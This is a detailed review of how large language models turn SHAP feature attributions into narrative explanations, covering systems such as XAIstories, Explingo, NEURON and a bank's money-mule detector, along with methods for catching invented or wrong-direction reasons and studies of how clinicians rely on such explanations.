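Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced XAIstories, which several later systems build on, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about why a model could have made its prediction. The instructions did not limit what reasons GPT-4 could add or require a source for them. In one story, about a student who the model predicted would fail mathematics, GPT-4 suggested that poor health could be affecting the student's ability to focus.

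In another story, a loan applicant lived in their own house, although the applicant was listed as a renter in the data. Anyone with the data can catch that mistake, and a better language model would probably avoid it. But nobody can tell from the data, even with a better language model, whether poor health affected the student's concentration. The prompt also included whether the prediction had turned out to be correct, which nobody knows when a real applicant is waiting for a decision.

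In a survey by Martens and colleagues, five data scientists objected that the stories relied on assumptions that might be wrong. Martens and colleagues accept this limitation, but note that people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story.

Tests of the approach also included images, such as a photograph of a lighthouse that a classifier had labelled a missile. Software blurred parts of the picture, and the label changed when it blurred a cloud. When given this result, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. When not given the result, it attributed the label to the lighthouse's long shape against the sky. The blurring test shows that the cloud affected the label, but not that it did so by looking like a trail.

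*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o the narrower task of converting SHAP values into readable text, such as a statement that 2,090 square feet of living space raised a house's predicted price by about $16,400. The developer writes a few example narratives to set the style. GPT-4o grades each new narrative for accuracy, completeness and style, and a formula grades its length. High-scoring narratives can serve as further examples in the prompt. A developer can hide low-scoring ones and show the usual chart instead, but the system does not rewrite them. Writing and grading a narrative cost about 0.4 cents.

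The handwritten examples can still introduce outside knowledge. One attributes part of a house's price to its "prime location", though the table gives only the neighbourhood's name and SHAP value. A language model that imitates this style may add similar judgements. The grader may miss these because Zytek and colleagues tuned its accuracy score on 50 narratives whose deliberate errors were wrong values and wrong directions, with no category for invented reasons.

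Zytek and colleagues leave the writing of reasons to future work. They imagine a narrative that attributes a 1930 house's higher price to its better building materials and unique history, and they expect such reasons to be valuable when a model has found an unexpected pattern. But a ready-made reason can also make a suspicious pattern look normal, as it might have done with the asthma pattern.

### Checking the draft against the SHAP table

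*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) divides the work among several components based on language models. A narrator writes the text. An evaluator extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. An optional critic turns any mismatches into instructions for the narrator, which revises the text. Out of 100 narratives written with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no critic, the number with detected mismatches fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions.

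The evaluator also extracts the reason given for each feature, worded so that someone could check it later, but the system never checks it. Correcting a feature's direction can even lead the narrator to invent a new reason. In one of He and Martens' cases, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance, as most people would expect. The narrator might similarly write that asthma raised the pneumonia patient's risk because asthma narrows the airways. The evaluator would catch the wrong direction, and the narrator would then have to say that asthma lowered the risk and give a new reason to match, without any new information about asthma.

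Some versions of the system include a component that suggests edits to improve the text's flow. In one draft, it suggested changing the statement that a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors" to "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The new sentence is clearer, but it turns a cautious guess about the student into a definite claim about the model.

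### Giving the writer clinical text

A developer can also put relevant medical information in the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) do this in *NEURON*, a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The language model receives the SHAP results, the patient's notes, related terms from the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, and a hand-built knowledge base. The knowledge base gives danger thresholds and short interpretations for 18 features, such as blood urea and urine output. Ordinary code prepares the statements about features and their effects to reduce the risk of error, and the language model then combines everything into an overall interpretation.

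Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values, on scales from 0 to 1.

| | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Overall (average) | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these scores "human-aligned", but another language model, gpt-oss:20b, produced them all. The researchers plan to have clinicians evaluate the system later. The scores are averages over 30 versions of the explanation, all based on the same patient data, so they do not show how well the system works across different patients.

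More than half of the overall gain came from sensemaking, and less than 1% came from faithfulness. Sensemaking is defined partly as organising the important features into an interpretive narrative, which a list of SHAP values is not meant to do. The scores therefore show that the judge preferred a narrative, but give little reason to think the narrative was more accurate.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the narratives covered 94% of the SHAP total. That total counts only the leading features and excludes the SNOMED-based numerical inputs, which have no individual meaning to explain. On a stricter measure, 72% of the required features had the correct name, value and direction.

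They compared the narratives' claims with the thresholds and expected directions in the knowledge base. A claim scored 1 for agreement, 0.6 for partial agreement, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction. The average was 0.68, not far above the 0.5 that a narrative would get for mentioning every feature neutrally. A faithful explanation can also score badly on such a test. If the knowledge base listed asthma as a danger, a narrative that correctly reported that asthma lowered the predicted risk would score 0.

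Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report checking each sentence against the retrieved text. The judge's faithfulness score did cover invented causes, but they acknowledge that the language model still added outside information despite explicit rules against it. The sample interpretation cites no sources. It attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs, and a clinician cannot tell whether this explanation came from the patient's notes, the knowledge base or the language model.

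Even the knowledge base relies partly on studies of other kinds of patients. Its age threshold of 65 years comes from a study of people with pneumonia. That threshold may be reasonable for heart failure too, but the reader should be able to see where it came from.

### Why a bank wanted prose

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. Each week it scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. An early version showed the analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret, partly because they had to know what features such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" meant. A narrative could instead describe a sudden rise in money coming into the account, compared with its longer history.

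Analysts said the narratives made alerts easier to review. This is plausible, but the evidence is feedback from a team of three over one month, and nobody measured how long reviews took. The share of alerts that correctly identified mules rose from 61% to 89%, but that compares the whole new system with the bank's old rules, so it does not show what the narratives contributed. Some of the narratives' benefit may also have come from describing features in plain words, which requires no outside domain knowledge.

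According to Zhang and colleagues, the prompt included instructions to cite only the ten features supplied and not to speculate, but also to give "red flags" that explained the risk score. One sample output listed five open accounts, more than 32 years of history and a recent burst of activity, and included the suggestion that the customer might be trying to use established accounts for illicit purposes. The listed features contain no information about motive. The 32 years may also be the customer's age rather than the length of the account history, because the detection model's most influential feature was the number of days since birth.

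Analysts confirmed that this customer was a mule. All 20 alerts that the bank used to compare language models also involved confirmed mules. The comparison therefore does not show what a language model would write if the system flagged an innocent customer and the prompt still asked for red flags.

### Forbidding reasons, allowing them or requiring a source

If a developer forbids the model from adding reasons, the narrative contains sentences like "Asthma lowered the estimated risk." Software can check every claim in such a narrative against the SHAP table, but readers still don't know why asthma lowered the estimate and may supply a wrong reason. Instructions alone are also unreliable, as the NEURON and OCBC examples show. Fixed templates are safer but produce stiffer prose.

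If the developer lets the language model write reasons freely, it can produce one for every feature, including a feature whose effect is a chance pattern in the data. This can be useful to someone investigating the predictive model. For example, a developer could ask for five competing explanations of the asthma pattern, including ways it might be an error, and then test them. It is much riskier to show one of those guesses to a clinician who has to decide whether to send the patient home.

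Requiring a source is the better choice for such decisions, but it takes more work. Putting medical text in the prompt is not enough, because the language model can ignore it or go beyond it. A stricter system would give the language model only reasons that specialists had reviewed. The language model could copy a reason and its source but not write its own, and software could check that the wording matched. If no reason fitted, the language model would state this in the narrative, which would warn users when a large effect had no reviewed reason.

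A list with one reason for each direction would have up to 92 entries for the 46 features of the readable pneumonia model. OCBC's 280 features would need up to 560, though many measure the same thing over different periods and could share a reason. Zhang and colleagues stress that no single feature identifies a mule, so the list would also have to cover combinations, which is harder because 280 features form 39,060 pairs. A bank would do better to start with known laundering patterns, such as a dormant account that suddenly becomes active, and write a sourced explanation for each. The language model could then choose among those explanations, and an analyst could check whether the chosen pattern was present in the account.

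## How domain reasons go wrong and how to test for it

Specialists who review a list of reasons need to know the five ways a reason can go wrong, because a check that catches one often misses the others. The examples in this table are invented and use the pneumonia model, whose only inputs are age, high blood urea and asthma.

| Fault | Example | What gives it away | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The lungs produce urea, so a high level means damaged lungs | No reliable source agrees | Look up the statement on its own, without the prediction |
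| A true fact with the wrong direction | Asthma raised the risk because it narrows the airways | The reason argues against the feature's actual effect | Compare the direction with the SHAP value |
| A true fact the model did not rely on | The patient smokes, and damaged lungs raised the risk | The model lacks this input, or its attribution is close to zero | Check the list of inputs, then change the feature and run the model again |
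| A correlation told as a cause | Bringing down the patient's urea would lower the risk of death | Advice to change the feature, or words such as "drives" | Look for a trial, or a study that adjusts for shared causes |
| A respectable reason for a proxy or a data error | Normal urea lowered the risk because it means healthy kidneys | The reason would sound just as good if the pattern were an accident | Inspect the raw records, and ask for reasons for random features |

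The urea explanation in the last row could mislead users if the hospital's software enters "normal" whenever a blood test is missing. Doctors often skip the test for patients who look well, so "normal" would be associated with survival partly because those patients were already likely to survive. If a laboratory then lost a very sick patient's sample, the software would enter "normal" and the model would lower that patient's predicted risk. The explanation would match the model, and a user who consulted a textbook would read that normal urea is a good sign. Only someone who checked whether the laboratory had reported a result would find the mistake.

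### Comparing the text with the model

The comparison with the model should come first because software can do it for every prediction. Doing it first also avoids the need to research the medical background of an effect that the model never computed.

The usual measures come from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, who adapted them from research on how much explanation methods disagree with one another. Value accuracy is the share of feature values in a narrative that match the data. Sign accuracy is the share of features whose direction matches the SHAP table, and rank accuracy is the share that appear at the right place in the order of importance. All three have the form

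accuracy = c / (n − m)

where n is the number of features in the narrative, m is the number for which the narrative leaves the value, direction or rank unclear, and c is the number it gets right.

Take this narrative for the pneumonia patient: "At 75, the patient's age raised the risk most. Asthma, which narrows the airways, raised it further, and so did high blood urea."

| Feature | Value | Direction | Rank |
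|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Right | Wrong, it lowered the risk | Wrong, second instead of first |
| Age | Right | Right | Wrong, first instead of second |
| High blood urea | Right | Right | Right |
| **Accuracy** | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **1 of 3** |

Rank accuracy is harsh here because asthma and age have almost equal attributions, 0.63 and 0.60, and swapping them counts as two errors. Sign accuracy is lenient. Two out of three sounds passable, but a reader who added up the effects as the narrative describes them would get a risk of 40.9% instead of the model's estimate of 16.4%.

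Scores from different papers are not always comparable. He and Martens count a value as correct if the narrative leaves it out, so a narrative with no numbers would get full marks for value accuracy.

To compute the measures automatically, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model fill in a form with each feature's value, direction and rank, using only the narrative. They tested this procedure on 60 narratives written from scrambled SHAP tables, and it reported errors in all of them. They also tried 60 narratives written by members of the research team. The procedure flagged eight, and seven of those did contain a mistake or an unclear statement. People got about 97% of the directions right, and the four language models in the study got between 96% and nearly 100%. A much shorter prompt reduced one language model's accuracy on direction from 96% to 77%.

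None of the three measures covers the remark that asthma narrows the airways. The form has a separate space for such assumptions, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score them by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive words (strictly, words or parts of words) the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

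If every word had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Unlikely statements should have higher perplexity, and "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

Perplexity worked as a test on isolated sentences. When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. It failed on assumptions from full narratives that language models had written from false SHAP tables. For two of the four language models, those assumptions had lower perplexity than the ones from correct tables, and for the other two the results were mixed. In a pilot, He and Martens also got uninformative results and dropped the measure.

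The failure makes sense because perplexity can detect odd sentences. A person who spoils a sentence on purpose leaves something odd in it, but a language model that has to explain a false effect produces the most natural-sounding explanation available. These smooth, wrong reasons are more dangerous than odd ones.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues applied the three measures using four datasets, on German loan applicants, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a model, selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, and paired that prediction with a decision such as a refused loan or a denied promotion. Five language models then explained the decision to each person using the three features with the largest SHAP values.

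| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

With three features per narrative, a sign accuracy of 71.2% means almost one wrong direction per narrative on average. At 98.6%, it means about one in every 24 narratives. More expensive language models were generally more accurate, and the two most expensive did best.

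Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the rejection. The two small language models made this error with more than half of all helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. Overall sign accuracy therefore overstates how well the small models follow the SHAP values, because a model that blamed every feature for the rejection would be right about all the harmful ones without looking at the table.

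In the German loan data, three values sound like bad news but are helpful: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

Work experience is the clearest example. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 narratives, GPT-4o mini counted it against the employee, on the grounds that people with more experience are more stable and committed. That belief is common and perhaps true, so a manager reading the narrative would have no reason to object, even though it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

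GPT-4o mini made this mistake regardless of who the employee was, but it still harmed some groups more. 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. They gave the right direction to 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees.

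The researchers tested whether the language model was reacting to age itself by relabelling the younger employees as older and changing nothing else. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 34% to 32%. The cause was the experience on the employee's record, so removing age and sex from the language model's input would not fix the problem.

Leaving age, sex and health out of the prompt made another error more common. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real data with the value most common among successful employees and then explained the invented value. It told people who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers". This happened in 6 of 38 cases with these attributes in the prompt and in 20 of 38 without them. Value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

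Language models also invented reasons when the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, but they were still assigned to remedial classes because the threshold was low, a 10% predicted chance of failing. An accurate narrative would have explained this. Instead, the two Mistral models described strengths as weaknesses, and some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed past challenges. Students in poor health more often had three top features that pointed towards passing (44% against 25%), so they received more of these errors.

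Sign accuracy does not catch reasons about features outside the top three. The student model did not use health, and the prompt stated this. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poor health, and in nearly half of those mentions health was presented as a factor in the outcome. When the researchers changed the health label of healthy students to "bad", mentions rose from 2% to 44%. A simple search of the narratives for features that the student model never received would catch this fault, and removing the health label from the prompt nearly eliminated it.

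Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most faithful language model, still explained decisions differently to applicants of different races. When the prompt included race, it told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but it left less room for the explanation because the narratives were limited to 250 words. They told non-white applicants about 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when race was hidden. In the student data, GPT-4.1 wrote in a less positive tone to boys than to girls, and relabelling girls as boys produced the same drop.

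These results come from one prompt template and one narrative per case. The researchers checked 100 narratives by hand and found that the software had extracted the claims fully correctly from 94 of them. That is accurate enough to support a difference as large as 71% versus 99%, but a difference of one or two percentage points between language models would mean little.

A narrative with a perfect score on all three measures can still contain claims that the measures don't check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a perfect score for a narrative to a loan applicant whose 48-month loan had counted most against the application. The prompt had asked for next steps, and the narrative advised the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months and build up the checking account. SHAP values alone cannot support such advice. To test it on the model, a developer would have to change the loan length and run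 the model again.

### Asking for the opposite reason

Once the direction is right, a developer can test whether the reason carries any information by reversing the sign in the SHAP table and asking for the reason again. If "asthma lowered the risk" and "asthma raised the risk" both get a confident explanation, neither explanation is evidence for the pattern.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They reversed the signs of the SHAP values and the order of importance, so that a table might show that scoring five goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award. The language models accepted and explained most of these reversals, and the perplexity scores suggest that the explanations sounded about as natural as the genuine ones. The experiment is only a partial test because it did not measure how confident or convincing the reasons were.

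Surprisingly, the language models restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of the reversed features, although they got at most about 4% of the directions wrong in the correct tables. They did this most often with a student's past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage. They did it much less often when either direction was easy to explain, as with an active social life, which could help a student's grades or hurt them.

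The test can therefore come out in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Result of reversing the sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions get equally good reasons | The reason says nothing about the direction | Leave it out, or find evidence that favours one direction |
| The language model resists the reversal | The real direction agrees with general knowledge | Keep the reason, but check directions separately, because the language model may be ignoring the table |
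| The reversed direction gets the better reason | The predictive model has learned something unexpected | Investigate the data before explaining anything |

Asthma would probably belong in the last row, because most people expect it to make pneumonia worse. A developer who kept only the reasons that fit general knowledge would discard the true explanation, that hospitals treat asthma patients sooner. The test measures how well a reason separates the two directions, but it cannot show which direction is right.

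Someone other than the language model should judge the reasons. A developer could have the language model write two reasons for each of the 46 features in the readable pneumonia model, one for the feature's real direction and one for the reverse, in separate sessions. A lung specialist who had never seen the pneumonia model would then pick the reason for the real direction from each pair. Guessing would give about 23 correct answers on average, and 30 or more only about 3% of the time. A score of 25 would show that the reasons are close to interchangeable.

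The facts in each pair also need comparing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that language models sometimes change a fact between two versions of a question to fit the answer they give. The paper interprets this as rationalisation, though it considers whether some of it comes from uneven recall. If a language model writes in one session that steroids protect the lungs and in the other that they weaken the lungs' defences, both claims may be true, but if it gives two different survival rates for the same patients, at least one is false.

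A related test leaves out the SHAP table. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) studied three small language models that predicted whether borrowers would repay. They asked each model whether each of 21 features would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all, then compared the answers with SHAP values computed for that model's own predictions. The two often disagreed. The models could not reliably report the direction in which features moved their predictions, which is a reason to be wary of asking any model to explain its own predictions.

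The question was also partly flawed, because a feature such as income can help or hurt an applicant depending on its value. A fairer question would include that value, and a developer could then use the answers as a baseline for narratives. If a language model guesses 90% of the directions correctly without the table, a sign accuracy of 92% with it is very little evidence that the model read the table.

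### Random features as a control

Domain reasons for a feature's importance need a comparison, just as a drug trial needs a placebo group because some patients get better anyway. Some features will predict the outcome even if the reason given for them is wrong, and some explanations will sound good even if they are false.

In cancer research, a gene signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour marks some process, such as wound healing or stem cell behaviour. Researchers often found that a signature predicted how long patients lived and took this as evidence that the process mattered in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested signatures that should have had nothing to do with cancer. One was based on how laughing after a meal affects blood cells, and another on the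 brains of mice that had lost fights. Both predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

They then built signatures from randomly drawn genes, and 77% of these were significantly associated with survival, compared with the roughly 5% expected at the usual significance threshold. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 predicted survival no better than random sets of the same size, and 11 did worse than the typical random set.

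The hidden factor was how fast the tumour's cells were dividing. Fast division is a well-known sign of a dangerous tumour, and it affects so many genes that more than half of those measured rose or fell with Venet and colleagues' index of cell division. When they adjusted for the index, most of the signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. Other researchers had tried to rule out cell division by removing the genes known to be involved in it, but this did not work because so many of the remaining genes also rose or fell with it.

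Venet and colleagues compare the problem to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. Lifespan and television ownership both depend on national wealth. Similarly, a signature for stem cells may be a proxy for cell division, in which case stem cell biology would be a plausible but wrong explanation for the pattern.

Supporters of one such signature replied in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*. They pointed out that a random signature could count as a success whether it predicted longer or shorter survival, while a biological theory predicts one of the two. Requiring a stated direction would halve the number of chance matches. They also argued that a genuine signature should work in several groups of patients.

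Both demands are sensible, but they do not vindicate the published signatures as a group. Even half of 77% is far more than chance should produce. Venet and colleagues also repeated the comparison in a second group of patients, where fewer than a third of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later generated 48,000 random signatures and got similar results, but it used the original patients, so it is not independent confirmation.

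Random gene signatures do not predict outcomes in every cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports testing more than five million of them. Only 1,138 predicted outcomes in all of the first three patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth. A result from breast cancer does not carry over even to another cancer, so developers have to run the control on their own data.

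For an ordinary predictive model, the simplest control is to add a few columns of random numbers, retrain the model and compute the SHAP values. A feature that matters no more than the random columns should not be given a domain reason. This control detects chance patterns but not proxies, because a proxy does predict the outcome. To detect a proxy, a developer has to adjust for the suspected common cause, as Venet and colleagues did with cell division.

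Whoever or whatever writes the reasons should also be tested with a control. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2023) gave five language models lists of genes and asked what the genes did together. Some lists came from a standard database of gene functions, some were drawn at random, and some were half from each source. The prompt asked for a confidence score and allowed the models to call the genes a "system of unrelated proteins" instead of naming a shared function.

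GPT-4 gave 87% of the random lists a confidence of zero and named no function for them. It gave high or medium confidence to 98% of the real lists, so a name from GPT-4 was some evidence that the genes belonged together. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named real functions about as well as GPT-4 did, but they were also confident about random lists, so a name from either was much weaker evidence. A test on real lists alone would have missed this difference.

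Language models do far worse when the question assumes that a pattern exists. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to "explain the regularity" in short series of numbers. All five correctly described every series that rose by a fixed amount, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. For random series, they gave a valid description or recognised the randomness only 27% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in steps before answering, managed 52%, and Llama 3.3 never succeeded. In the remaining cases, the models described a rule that the numbers did not follow.

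The wording of the question probably accounts for some of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it, because they also used different tasks and language models. A prompt that requires a reason for every feature resembles the one about number series, and a developer can easily add the option of answering that no reason is known. Newer language models also seem better at using such an option. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) tested many language models on gene questions whose correct answer was "no right answer", and the larger and more recent ones generally did better, though their success still varied with the kind of fact.

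Ye (2026) ran a harder test on GPT-4.1 in *PathGround*. A pathway is a set of genes that work together in some process, and two public databases list the genes in each. Ye drew 229 gene lists from these databases and mixed unrelated genes into some of them. One list had 15 genes involved in releasing energy from food and a few connected with interferon, a protein that helps fight viruses. GPT-4.1 named interferon signalling as one of the pathways, though only two genes on the list belonged to it. A few famous genes can pull an explanation towards a familiar subject. The word "asthma" might similarly lead a model to repeat whatever doctors most often say about asthma.

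Ye shuffled the genes in 60 of the lists, and GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. It usually kept the main pathway and replaced a secondary one. Shuffling is an easy way to test any system that writes reasons, because a reason that disappears when the features are reordered did not depend on the evidence alone.

### Checking the source

A citation can make a reason look supported even when the source does not exist, does not contain the claim, or concerns different patients. Checking that something exists is easy, but checking that it fits the data is more useful, and the results can differ widely. In Ye's audit, 96.7% of the pathways that GPT-4.1 named existed in the databases, but only 70.8% had enough members on the gene list. To count as enough, there had to be at least three members, and they had to be either more than chance would explain or at least 8% of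 the list.

Even pathway names drawn at random from the databases always passed the existence check, but the gene lists supported only 4.8% of them. The 70.8% figure may make GPT-4.1 look slightly worse than it is, because the two databases divide biology differently and a reasonable name can match the wrong entry. However, the gap remained under all 48 versions of the support rule that Ye tried.

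Cautious wording is not a reliable sign that a claim is supported either. GPT-4.1, whose prompt encouraged caution, used such wording in 93.8% of the unsupported claims and 91.2% of the supported ones. Ye's software searched for words such as "activated" and "driven", which turn membership in a pathway into a claim about cause and effect. This search is quick and still worth running, but it will miss phrases such as "plays a central role in".

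In a study by Hu and colleagues, four scientists reviewed 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about gene lists and could verify every fact in 88% of them. A separate system, also based on GPT-4, then searched for papers to support the sentences and returned 489 citations. The title or abstract clearly supported the sentence for 383 citations, but not for the other 106, or 22%. The reviewers read only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may contain the fact in the main text.

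The two figures measure different things, because a true sentence can have a useless citation, which won't help a reader check whether the sentence is true. One of the false sentences was that a gene helps control cell division, when its known role is in forming fat tissue. That claim would seem plausible in an explanation about cancer.

Some systems do this checking while they write. GeneAgent, developed at the US National Institutes of Health, compares its claims with expert-maintained databases, according to the NIH, and the team tested it on 1,106 gene sets. Checking against an outside source is better than asking a language model to confirm its own claims. But the same system writes the claims and chooses how to check them, so an independent audit is still useful. Ye suggests auditing systems like GeneAgent to see whether the databases give their claims better support or only better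 vocabulary.

When a prediction comes with a reason, a reviewer has to confirm the claim, its direction and the population in the source. Suppose the reason given is that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die in hospital, and the source cited is one of these invented studies.

| What the cited study found | Claim | Direction | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients in hospital with pneumonia have asthma | No, it did not compare deaths | – | Yes |
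| Hospital patients with both conditions die more often | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patients treated at home for pneumonia die less often if they have asthma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital patients with pneumonia die less often if they have asthma | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four would turn up in a search for asthma and pneumonia, so a check that looks only for matching subjects would accept them all. A language model can help check the claim and the direction by copying out the sentence that supports the reason. A person can then compare that sentence with the reason in a few seconds. If no such sentence exists, the citation fails.

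The population is harder to check because it seldom appears in the sentence that reports the result. A reviewer may have to look in the methods section for the patients' ages, where they were treated and whom the researchers excluded. Hu and colleagues did not check this, and reading abstracts alone would often not have been enough. A study that fails only the population check can still be worth citing if the explanation names the patients it covered. "Among patients treated at home, those with asthma died less often" is accurate, and a hospital doctor can see that it is not about their own patients.

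## What readers do with the explanations

Even when the source of a reason passes every check, the reason can lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis. Few experiments have measured how often this happens. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review that covers clinicians' responses to explanations, counts 33 studies that measured trust and six that measured safety. Trust rose in 24 of the 33. Safety improved in two of the six and got worse in two.

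Acceptance, satisfaction and confidence are easier to record than the quality of decisions, but all three can rise while decisions get worse. Ye and Johnson's study of auditors measured acceptance.

### How far clinicians move towards the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) is the most direct test of adding medical reasons to SHAP values. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery made each decision twice, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was either a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

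The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The surgeon moved 3 of the 4 units toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the surgeon had ignored the system and 1 if the surgeon had copied it.

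| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all 63 clinicians | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Senior doctors (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction score | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

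Senior doctors gave the bare result the least weight, as one might expect given their greater experience. With the clinical interpretation, they moved as far towards the advice as the residents did. The effect varied by department. Emergency doctors went from 0.43 to 0.83, while surgeons went only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

None of these numbers depends on whether the advice was right. If the patient in the example needed 2 units, the surgeon's 0.75 reflects a mistake, and a more persuasive explanation might have made that mistake bigger. The abstract lists acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability as outcomes, but doesn't say how many recommendations were wrong. It reports that acceptance correlated with the other three, but a persuasive explanation of bad advice could produce the same correlation.

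The version with a clinical interpretation also had the most text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of having more to read.

### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

To measure the benefit of advice, an experiment has to record what people would have answered alone and then look at the cases where the advice could change the outcome. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) does this with two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues.

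adoption of correct advice = cases where the reader switched to the right answer / cases where the reader started wrong and the advice was right

resistance to incorrect advice = cases where the reader kept the right answer / cases where the reader started right and the advice was wrong

Perfectly appropriate reliance would put both adoption and resistance at 100%. Someone who copies every answer scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and someone who ignores the system scores the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more compliant raises adoption and lowers resistance, while one that helps them judge the advice can raise both.

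The effect on accuracy also depends on how often each kind of case comes up. If a is the share of all cases in which the reader starts wrong and the advice is right, and b is the share in which the reader starts right and the advice is wrong, then

change in accuracy = a × adoption − b × (1 − resistance)

Suppose both rates are 65%. With a at 20% and b at 5%, accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points. With a at 5% and b at 20%, it falls by almost 4 points, although the readers behave the same way. A rise in accuracy may therefore show only that the system was better than its users, and if a study reports nothing else, a hospital cannot learn from it what will happen when the system is wrong.

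### Answers with citations

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it cites. In their experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

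The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Both reliance rates were close to 64% overall, but they were very different when the researchers split the decisions by the physician's opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
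|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

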